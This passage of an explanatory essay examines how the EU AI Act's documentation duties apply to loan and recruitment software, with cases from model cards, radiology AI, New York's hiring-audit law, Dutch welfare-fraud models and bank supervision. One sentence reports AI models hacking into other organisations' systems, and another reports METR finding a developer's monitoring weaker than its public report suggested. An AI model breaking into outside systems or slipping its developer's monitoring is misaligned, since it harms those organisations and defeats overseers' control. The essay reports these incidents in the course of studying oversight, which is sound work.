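Keeping the documentation from the public makes this harder to detect. The applicant might not understand it, but a journalist, researcher or consumer group could, and might notice that the company had left out an obvious comparison. Public instructions for use only partly make up for this, because they may omit the group results, and the test reports remain secret.

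One argument for this arrangement is that the company is liable for what it states. It signs the declaration of conformity, named employees sign the test reports, and false answers to an authority carry a fine. Liability works best against statements that an inspector can prove wrong, such as an accuracy figure. It does little to stop a company from choosing groups selectively or being optimistic about what is appropriate, because neither is clearly false.

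An inspector with the power to run the system on loan applications she chooses does not have to take the company's word for anything a test can measure. She can then use the documentation mainly to find claims to test and decide where to look. Even its gaps can be useful. If the company reports no results for self-employed applicants, for example, she can start with them.

Documentation may also change what a company does before any inspection. To report the model's accuracy for self-employed applicants, the company has to measure it, and an engineer who sees 74 per cent can still collect more loan records from self-employed people and retrain the model. The record is also dated, so if a refused applicant's case reaches an authority in 2030, the company cannot claim it was unaware of a weakness its own staff signed off in 2027. This also gives a cynical company a reason not to measure anything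 it would rather not know. Annex IV's requirement for group results only partly limits this, because the provider chooses the groups.

Self-assessment is therefore defensible where authorities inspect often enough to make a careless or selective account risky. How often that is can be roughly estimated. Suppose the small company would have to spend €100,000 on proper testing and documentation, and faces the maximum fine of €600,000 if an inspector finds that it has not done so. If the authority inspects one system in 50 each year, chosen at random, the chance that it inspects this one at least once in ten years is:

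1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

The expected fine is then about €110,000, slightly more than the cost of complying. If the authority inspects only one system in 100 each year, the expected fine falls to about €57,000, and a company that cared only about money would not comply. The estimate leaves out the sales lost if the authority withdraws the product, which could matter more than the fine. Complaints would also lead inspectors to some offenders sooner than random inspections would. But not every inspection finds the breach, and few fines reach the maximum.

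### Whether authorities have the staff and skills

Article 70 of the Act requires member states to give their authorities enough money and enough permanent staff with in-depth knowledge of AI, data, fundamental rights and the relevant standards. Many countries were slow to set up the authorities, and the European Union feared that the delay would jeopardise the "effective entry into application" of the duties for high-risk systems.

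The 2026 amendment gives more support to the AI Office than to national authorities. It promises the office adequate resources, and its preamble calls for enough permanent specialists. The office can appoint outside experts and auditors, and recover the full cost of its supervision from companies that break the rules. The amendment adds no comparable promise of staff for national authorities, which will supervise most credit-scoring and recruitment systems, and it does not give the number of inspectors they have. National authorities can consult the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, but may have to pay for the advice.

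The authorities' skills will probably vary by sector. Financial supervisors have long reviewed the statistical models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need, so they already employ people who can question a default rate or ask for a test on different borrowers. An authority that has never examined a statistical model will find it much harder to check software that ranks job applicants, even though the Act gives it the same powers.

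## Systems built on another company's general-purpose model

The company behind the loan software trained its own model, so an inspector can put all her questions to one firm. Many companies instead build on a general-purpose model that another company trained. Suppose a small company sells software that ranks job applicants. For each application, the software sends the CV, the job description and a written instruction, called a prompt, over the internet to a large language model, which returns a score from 0 to 100. An employer interviews the applicants with the highest scores.

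Recruitment is a high-risk use and the small company is the provider, so it has to write the technical documentation and carry out the conformity assessment, even though the model that does the scoring runs on its supplier's computers. Its engineers face the supplier's secrecy as well as the mismatch between how models work and how people reason, which was the only obstacle for the loan company's engineers.

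### What the recruitment company can document alone

Annex IV requires the company to describe any pre-trained model it uses and how it integrated that model. For several other entries, the company has only some of the required information.

| Annex IV entry | What the recruitment company can write | What only the model's maker knows |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Name and version of the model, the prompt, the settings | How it trained the model |
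| Design choices | Why it chose this model, and what the score should measure | What it trained the model to optimise for, and why |
| Training data | Very little | Where the data came from, and how it selected and filtered them |
| Accuracy and limits | Results on its own test CVs | Failures it has found in its own tests |
| Changes | Updates to its own software | What it changes in the model, and when |

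Testing can make up for some of this. The company can score 1,000 old applications that experienced recruiters have already judged, and compare the results for different groups. It can also swap the names on CVs, or remove one item at a time, such as a university or a career break, and see how much the score changes. None of these tests requires the model's parameters.

But the recruitment company will find only the failures it looks for. If the model gives lower scores to people writing in a second language, its maker may have noticed this while testing for something else, but the recruitment company would have to suspect the problem and then collect enough suitable CVs to check.

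The maker may also change the model after the company has finished testing. Suppose the company runs the same 500 CVs through its software every night. Because the model's answers vary at random, between 6 and 14 applicants usually move on or off the shortlist. If 45 move one night, the company can conclude that the maker has probably changed something, but it can't tell what changed or whether the new ranking is better.

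Model makers often announce changes to released models poorly. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine makers on what they disclose about these changes, and they averaged 44 per cent of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, with 62 per cent, and Meta scored lowest. The study also examined seven companies that run other makers' models for customers. Most met three of its four criteria, but they disclosed too little about changes to the original model and about their own alterations, such as storing the parameters less precisely to save computing power.

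### What the model's maker must tell whom

Under Article 53, makers of general-purpose models have had their own documentation duties since 2 August 2025. Makers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. The recruitment company's duties begin in December 2027, so it should have its supplier's documents in time.

| Reader | What the reader receives |
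|---|---|
| AI Office and national authorities | The full documentation listed in Annex XI, on request |
| Recruitment company | The shorter information listed in Annex XII, plus anything its contract adds |
| Public | A summary of the content used for training |
| Employer | The recruitment company's instructions for use |
| Job applicant | The employer's explanation, if she has a right to one |

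The training data themselves, and the parameters of a closed model, normally stay with the maker.

Annex XI, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*, covers much of the information the recruitment company lacks. The maker must describe how it trained the model, its key design choices and the reasons for them, where the data came from, how it selected that data, and how it looked for biases. For models with systemic risk (the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm), it must also describe in detail its evaluations and any tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave.

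One item covers the goal the model should optimise and "the relevance of the different parameters", in almost the same words as Annex IV. The maker therefore has to write the paragraph the recruitment company needs, but has to show it only to the authorities. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that Annex XII gives the company only high-level information about the model, its development and the origin of its data.

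There is a case for this difference, because authorities must keep trade secrets confidential, while a maker with thousands of business customers could hardly keep a secret that it had to share with all of them. But according to the Act's preamble, companies building on a model need "a good understanding" of it to meet their own obligations, and Annex XII lists only the minimum information they must receive. The recruitment company could reasonably argue that it should be told about a known weakness in reading CVs, even though the maker could keep its training methods secret.

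An inspector who requests documents from both the recruitment tool's provider and the model's maker may end up knowing more about the tool than its provider does. She would still have to work out what the maker's general description of the model means for ranking job applicants, because the maker did not write it with recruitment in mind.

The public summary is mainly for copyright holders. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the summary should help them assess what content a maker used and whether the maker followed the rules on collecting it. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the summary must list the websites that supplied the most data. The recruitment company might discover from this list that the model learned from a large careers forum, but not what it learned there about people with career breaks.

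### Voluntary forms and private contracts

A maker can organise its information with the Model Documentation Form in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The form has space for details such as the model's intended purpose, known limitations and integration requirements. Signing the code is voluntary. Punzi and colleagues find that the form largely follows the two annexes. The form therefore gives the recruitment company little additional information.

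The written agreement between provider and supplier under Article 25(4) should go further, because it must cover what the provider needs to comply with the Act. For the recruitment company, a good agreement would include notice before any change to the model, access to the old version for a fixed period, and the maker's test results for the languages applicants write in. But the requirement takes effect only when the other high-risk duties do, and a small software company has little power to negotiate with one of the world's largest AI companies.

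The Act encourages the AI Office to publish voluntary model contract terms, which small companies could cite. The office had not done so when Punzi and colleagues wrote their paper. Meanwhile, companies can borrow from sample clauses, including a set that was drafted, with the Commission's support, for public bodies that buy AI.

The company could instead choose an open model, whose parameters anyone can download. It could then keep the same version for as long as it liked and run tests that a closed model doesn't allow. But makers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk, so the company might receive less documentation than it would with a closed one. Open releases also usually leave out the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the full information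 about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

### The hardest of 488 questions

Punzi and colleagues worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the Act's requirements into a checklist for recruitment tools like this one. They assumed that the company uses another firm's language model without training it further. The checklist has 94 items and 488 questions, which are not ranked by difficulty. The researchers give examples of the evidence a company could collect and mark what is available only with an open model.

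The company can easily answer many of the questions, such as which model it uses, whether the maker has signed the Code of Practice, what its prompt contains and how much randomness it allows in the answers. Other questions take more work, but the company can answer them without the supplier's help. For instance, if the model extracts qualifications from each CV before scoring it, the company has to check whether this step introduces errors, which it can do by comparing a few hundred extracts with the original CVs.

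The hardest questions concern what happens inside the model or at the supplier:

- **Can the company see the whole computation behind a score, including the supplier's part?** With a closed model, the honest answer is no. The researchers suggest relying on the maker's model card and justifying the measures used to test the scores. With an open model, the company could document more of the calculation but still not follow it.
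- **Which groups did training not prepare the system to handle?** The company can test the groups for which it has enough CVs. It cannot tell which others the maker's data left out.
- **How does the company prevent the supplier's changes from producing inconsistent results?** It can detect changes with nightly tests, and have a fallback ready. It cannot stop the maker from changing a closed model, unless the contract says so.

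The questions omit the most difficult entry, which is training data. The checklist marks Annex IV's section on training data as not applicable because the recruitment company does no training. The qualifier "where relevant" makes this reading defensible, but under it a company could complete the whole checklist without documenting anything about the data that shaped every score. If the model had learned to associate engineering with men, the documentation might show the effect in the test results but would not include the likely cause.

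The same checklist includes a better way to handle such gaps, a question about which Annex IV entries the company could not fully complete. An inspector could use an honest answer to see exactly what to request from the model's maker. But admitting gaps fits awkwardly with the exercise's stated aim of showing that the system satisfies every item. The researchers leave trials with real recruitment systems to future work, so how the checklist works in practice is also unknown.

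### How much model makers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what model makers reveal publicly. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. The researchers gathered the information on the other six, with some help from an AI agent whose findings they checked.

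| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The fall in 2025 is partly due to changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its indicators, made several of them harder to meet, and added four companies, all of which scored poorly. But some of the decline reflects less disclosure. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 to 30 per cent.

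Training data was among the topics that companies disclosed least about, so the recruitment company is unlikely to find the missing entry in public sources. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model. A model trained on the test questions can score higher than its ability warrants, which is another reason for the recruitment company to test with CVs that have never been online.

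IBM scored 95, which shows that a maker can disclose far more than most do. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses and averaged 78, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. A recruitment company that needs documentation can therefore gain a lot by choosing a supplier that discloses more, if that supplier's model is good enough at reading CVs. However, the index is a limited guide because it leaves out what makers tell customers or authorities in private, and it covers models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer ones have since replaced.

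Scores also depend on which questions are asked. *MÖVE* (2026), a study of language models for the German public sector, rated 39 models on 21 criteria based on the Act's documentation requirements. The models averaged 64 per cent. The Swiss model Apertus 70B, which its developers designed with the Act in mind, scored highest, at 90 per cent.

Published documents can also give a better impression than the full record would. In October 2026, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's report on the risks of its models. Examples withheld from the public version led METR to judge the company's monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested.

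### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after those rules began to apply. According to the European Commission, the office discussed compliance during that year with the makers of the most advanced models, most of whom had signed the Code of Practice. It can now inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A maker that refuses to supply information also risks a fine.

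Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model makers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Makers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that a Commission spokesman confirmed on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests.

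The requests concerned security, safety and copyright, and followed several incidents in which AI models had hacked into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. If so, the power to demand documents is already useful. But the reported topics do not include whether model makers give companies such as the recruitment firm enough information to comply with their own duties.

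The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets those companies report makers that breach Articles 53 to 55. The recruitment company could use it if its supplier withheld the information listed in Annex XII, but not merely because the supplier refused better terms under Article 25(4). It might hesitate to report a supplier on which its whole product depends. The Commission tries to make reporting easier by keeping reports confidential, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), but a maker with few customers in recruitment could probably guess who had complained.

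## What earlier documentation duties have achieved

Companies and public bodies documented their models long before the AI Act, some by choice and others because a law or a supervisor required it. None of these arrangements matches the Act exactly, but researchers, auditors and journalists have examined several of them, and in a few cases obtained enough material to check whether the documents were true.

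### Voluntary model cards

Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a trained model, encourages developers to add a model card. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on the site on 1 October 2022 and found that 32,111 of them, or 43 per cent, had a card. Those models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads.

The researchers then used software to search each card for words typical of each section, such as "CO2" for environmental impact.

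| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually described how they had made the model, but much less often how well it worked or where it failed. By an automated count of topics, only 27 per cent of evaluation sections, or about 4 per cent of all model cards, included performance figures. Those figures tended to cover the whole test set without separate results for groups. The imbalance was growing, because the share of cards with a training section was rising while the share with a limitations section was falling.

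Model-building software appears to have written about 85 per cent of the environmental sections from a standard text. Automation can evidently fill in a section that few developers would write themselves if a computer can measure the contents, as it can with energy use. It does not work for warnings about misuse, because a person has to think of them.

To test whether model cards affect downloads, Liang and colleagues chose 42 popular models with little or no documentation. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each, which took about 40 minutes per model. The team compared these models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models that got no new card.

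The results conflict. For 16 models, downloads rose by 29 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 11 to 48), while downloads in the comparison group barely changed. For the other 26, whose cards went online a week earlier, downloads rose by 2.2 per cent, about the same as in the comparison group. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch, but the dates they give place Thanksgiving in the later batch's follow-up period too. Downloads are also a poor measure of a card's usefulness, because an accurate card should sometimes reduce them by showing people that a model is unsuitable for their needs.

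A smaller and more recent survey, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), rated 100 cards from the same site. More than 90 per cent covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, and roughly 60 per cent named uses the model was not intended for. Only about 20 per cent addressed interpretability. The sample and checklist differ from those of 2022, so the higher figures do not prove that developers have improved.

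### Medical AI sold in Europe

EU law on medical devices requires makers of medical AI to compile a technical file. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body assesses the manufacturer's compliance before sale. The file is confidential, so researchers can study only what manufacturers publish.

*A trustworthy AI reality-check* examined the information available on 14 certified radiology products in the second-highest risk class. The researchers searched vendors' websites, scientific publications and the EU's database of medical devices for answers to 55 questions about how each product was developed, tested and meant to be used. A full answer earned one point and a partial answer half a point. The products scored between 6.4 and 60.9 per cent, with a median of 29.1 per cent, or 16 points out of 55. The biggest gaps were in training data, ethical questions such as patients' consent,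 and limits on use, including warnings about particular groups of patients.

A low score means that a hospital comparing products, or a patient, cannot find the missing answers in public. It does not mean that the technical file is poor, since the notified body may have seen all of those answers. Even the basic statement of what a product is for can be interpreted in different ways. *How AI should be used in radiology* points out that the EU's legal definition of a device's intended purpose does not specify exactly what such a statement must contain. Those details appear elsewhere in the law.

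Other researchers have looked for published evidence that the products work. Kicky van Leeuwen and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (2021), found no peer-reviewed study for 64 of 100 certified products. Only 18 of the 100 had evidence that went beyond accuracy to effects on doctors' decisions, patients or costs. Noa Antonissen and colleagues repeated the search in 2025 with the 173 products certified by 2023. The share with any peer-reviewed evidence had risen from 36 to 66 per cent, and the share with evidence beyond accuracy from 18 to 31 per cent. Fewer than half of the studies were independent of the manufacturer.

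This is real progress, but the documentation duty may not have caused it. Stricter rules for medical devices began to apply in 2021, and in the same period researchers had more time to study many of the products. About a third of the certified products still had no published study at all, so a hospital can tell from a certificate that the manufacturer passed an assessment, but not on what grounds.

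### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, instead requires public disclosure from employers that use software to score or select people for jobs and promotions. Each year they must have an independent auditor compare how the software treats applicants by sex and race, and publish a summary of the audit. They must also tell applicants that they use such software.

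The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. US employment regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

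Few employers published audit reports or notices to applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students acted as job seekers in autumn 2023 and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

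These numbers cannot show how many employers broke the law. The law applies only if the software replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement, which under the city's rules depends on how much weight the employer gives the score. Two employers can therefore use the same software and only one of them may owe an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders cannot see that decision. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer owed one.

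Some employers apparently did have to publish an audit but withheld it. In a companion study, several auditors reported that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This may be rational, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, whereas a published ratio below 0.8 could help rejected applicants win a much larger discrimination case. The AI Act's confidentiality has an advantage here, because a company risks less by recording a bad result if only an authority will read it.

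The EU's public register would also reduce uncertainty about which duties apply to which providers, since it includes those that rely on the exception for low-risk uses. But a provider that believes its software falls outside Annex III altogether does not register, so the uncertainty seen in New York would remain for such companies.

### Whether New York's audits are accurate

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios out of 386. The two results are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to count towards the 53 per cent.

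The larger problem was the data. Auditors may use test data if there are too few real applicants, and 16 per cent of the reports did so. Some of these audits used randomly generated applicant scores, so their ratios do not measure how the software treats people. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes little or no data on its own applicants.

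In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If the software selected s of n people known to belong to a group, and x further applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between two limits:

s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit is the ratio if all the applicants whose group is unknown belonged to the group in question and the software rejected them. The upper limit is the ratio if it selected them all. Suppose it selected 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and that 20 more applicants did not give their sex. The published ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. If the 20 were all women and the software rejected them, the rate for women falls to 45 / 120, or 37.5 per cent, and the ratio to 0.75. If it selected them all, the ratio rises to 1.08.

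Under this extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios that the researchers could check might actually be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure was 28 per cent. So an audit with accurate numbers can still give a reader little reason for confidence. Some companies nevertheless made sweeping claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases".

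### What the city did with the audits

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the city's AI hiring law up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department had not used its own investigation procedure or consulted the city's technology office.

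New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 relied mainly on complaints, which had little chance of reaching the department responsible. When state auditors called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring software, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for a firm that carries out the bias audits the law requires, so stricter enforcement would bring it business.

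The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It will track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask some of them to demonstrate their software. But it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to pursue all of the potential violations the state had identified. It argued that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The shortage of complaints does not support that view, because most test calls were misrouted.

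The department has since become more ambitious. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. As of November 2026, the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. These would allow it to check the calculations in an audit, which it had mostly failed to do before.

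### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

In Rotterdam, outsiders were able to compare a system's documents with the system itself. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. In an average year, the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring recipients. The model used 315 facts about each person and combined 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions. It was a black box in practice because nobody could follow a score through so many branches.

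Journalists from Lighthouse Reports spent two years asking for the system. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, explains that the city first released documents and code, and later the trained model. It refused to release the training data and sent charts of the data instead, but the file with the charts accidentally contained thousands of real records without names.

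| Material | What the journalists learned from it |
|---|---|
| List of the 315 facts | They included age, gender, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance |
| Internal ranking of the facts | Age mattered nearly three times as much as the next most important fact |
| Internal evaluation | The model was only 50 per cent better at finding fraud than random selection |
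| Code and staff handbook | The city had written a script to check for bias, which the handbook did not mention and nobody used |
| Training data | Only 52 people were under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880 |
| The model itself | Which groups it flagged more often, and by how much |

The journalists got the results in the last row by making two copies of the data. They gave everyone poor Dutch in one copy and good Dutch in the other, left everything else the same, and ran both through the model. People with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be in the high-risk group. When the journalists combined several traits to describe a migrant mother, the model flagged her more than five times as often as a single Dutch man with the opposite traits.

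In the real data, women's scores were on average 0.01 higher than men's, a seemingly negligible gap. When the journalists changed only the recorded gender, the gap grew to almost 0.02, because other differences between the men and women had been hiding part of the effect. The journalists could not have found this from the list of facts or a simple comparison of average scores, which is why such experiments are necessary.

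The city withheld information on which people had committed fraud, so the journalists could show which people the model flagged more often, but not which ones it flagged wrongly. The training data also differed from the city's welfare population, so the exact ratios may not have held in daily use.

### Would a description have been enough?

Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that examining the model's categories against the history of Dutch welfare could have revealed the bias before the city used the model. There is evidence for this in an article carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, which reports that the city paused the system in 2021 after government-backed auditors warned that some of the data risked biased results and that citizens could not find out whether the model had flagged them. The journalists did not yet have the model.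 The Dutch Court of Audit had identified fluency in Dutch as a variable that could lead to discrimination, and it needed only a list of the variables and some knowledge of the country to do so.

But a list cannot show the direction or size of an effect. A reader who saw "age" on it would not know whether the model rated young or old people as higher risk. Seeing "language spoken", a reader might assume that the model flagged speakers of every foreign language more often, yet Braun and colleagues found that Turkish speakers were under-represented in the high-risk group. The description was enough to justify an investigation, but measuring the bias required the model and data to run through it.

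The unused script is harder to excuse than any missing document, because Rotterdam had already decided which groups to check and written the code, and running it would have taken very little time. The city told the journalists that it suspended the model after other internal checks found bias that it could not remove, even after changing the list of facts four times. France's social security agency also neglected to test, confirming that it had never audited its own fraud model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

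### Amsterdam's pilot

*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes the city's careful attempt to build a model, called Smart Check, that would pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. The city limited the model to 15 facts and left out gender, nationality and age. It chose a readable type of model, from the same family as the one Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia. It also consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients, and the council opposed the project.

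Tests on past cases showed that the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens, even though it was not given anyone's nationality. The developers gave some training cases more weight than others, which largely removed the difference. In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications. The bias returned, this time against Dutch citizens and women. The model was also no better than caseworkers at finding the applications worth investigating, and the city abandoned it.

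Amsterdam's documentation did not make the model fair, and earlier test results poorly predicted how the model would perform in real use. But the documentation helped the city discover these problems during a pilot, whereas Rotterdam used its model for about four years. Amsterdam also had less reason to keep a flawed model than a software company would, because it could drop Smart Check and go on processing applications as before, while a company that drops its only product has nothing to sell.

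### Bank models

Banks have the longest experience with documentation duties. US supervisors published guidance on examining credit-scoring models in 1997, and in 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued broader guidance on all models. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to list their models and document each one in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked, what it assumed and what its limits were. People who had not built the model and had no stake in it were to check it, and they needed enough authority to have it changed. The AI Act's internal control does not require such independence, so the employee who approves the loan software may be a close colleague of the one who built it.

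Independent checks can still fail. In early 2012 JPMorgan Chase introduced a new model to measure the risk of certain trades, after an internal review group had approved it. The bank later lost about $6 billion on those trades. According to its own 2013 report on the losses, staff ran the model by copying figures between spreadsheets by hand, and one formula mistakenly divided the difference between two rates by their sum instead of their average. Because the sum is twice the average, the market looked half as volatile as it was. The model did not cause the losses by itself, but it made the risk look smaller. A description of the intended method would have been correct, so someone would have had to compare it with the spreadsheet to find the mistake.

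Between 2016 and 2021 the European Central Bank carried out 200 on-site investigations of the models that 65 large banks used to calculate how much capital they needed. Supervisors had already approved these models, and EU law required banks to document and validate them, but the investigators still found more than 5,000 shortcomings. Correcting the models raised the banks' risk-weighted assets, the total on which their capital requirements depend, by about €275 billion. This is the clearest case of an authority using its access to get models changed. The work took about five years and teams of specialists, far more than most national authorities are likely to devote to software for loans or recruitment.

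The banking rules also protect banks rather than loan applicants. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". If a model wrongly refuses a reliable borrower, the bank loses a little interest, but she may be unable to buy a car she needs for work. A bank can therefore manage its model risk very well and still treat some applicants unfairly, which discrimination law has to address separately.

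### Looser rules in the United States, wider ones in Canada

On 17 April 2026 the US agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that they also withdrew the 1997 guidance on credit scoring. The new text keeps the principle that independent experts should challenge a model, but it mainly addresses banks with more than $30 billion in assets and lets them decide how thoroughly to check each model. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The new text has only two sentences on documentation, which it describes as helpful.

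The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. It would therefore cover a neural network that a US bank trained on past loans to score applicants, but not a large language model that the bank asked to judge them, even though the language model is harder to understand. The Federal Reserve says banks should still apply suitable controls to the excluded systems. According to KPMG, the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI models, including generative AI and AI agents.

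A revised guideline from Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and extends model-risk management beyond banks to the insurers and other financial institutions that OSFI supervises. It expressly covers AI and machine learning. Institutions will have to keep an inventory of their models and match the amount of documentation and review to the risk. In a few years it may be possible to compare the two countries, though their banks differ in many other ways.

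### Written, accurate and acted on

Asking whether documentation works mixes up three questions, and these cases answer them very differently.

Model cards, the radiology products and New York's law are the most direct evidence on whether documentation gets written. When developers were free to choose, they left the limitations section out of most model cards. A legal duty helps only if someone can tell who is bound by it, and in New York nobody could. The radiology study measured only public information, so we can't tell from its low scores how complete the confidential files are.

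The evidence on whether documentation is accurate comes from New York's later audits, where the calculations often rested on missing or invented data, and from Rotterdam, Amsterdam and the banks, where people could run or inspect the models. Counting sections or published reports cannot show whether documentation is accurate. Rotterdam's list of facts was true but did not show which groups the model flagged. In Amsterdam, the test results were correct for past cases but wrong about new ones.

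The download experiment provides little evidence about whether anyone acts on what documentation shows. New York had public audits, but an authority overlooked most of the audits' faults. Rotterdam had a bias check, but nobody ran it. Amsterdam dropped its model, and the European Central Bank made banks correct their models. In the last two cases, the people with the evidence could also stop or change the model, and they had a strong reason to examine the evidence.
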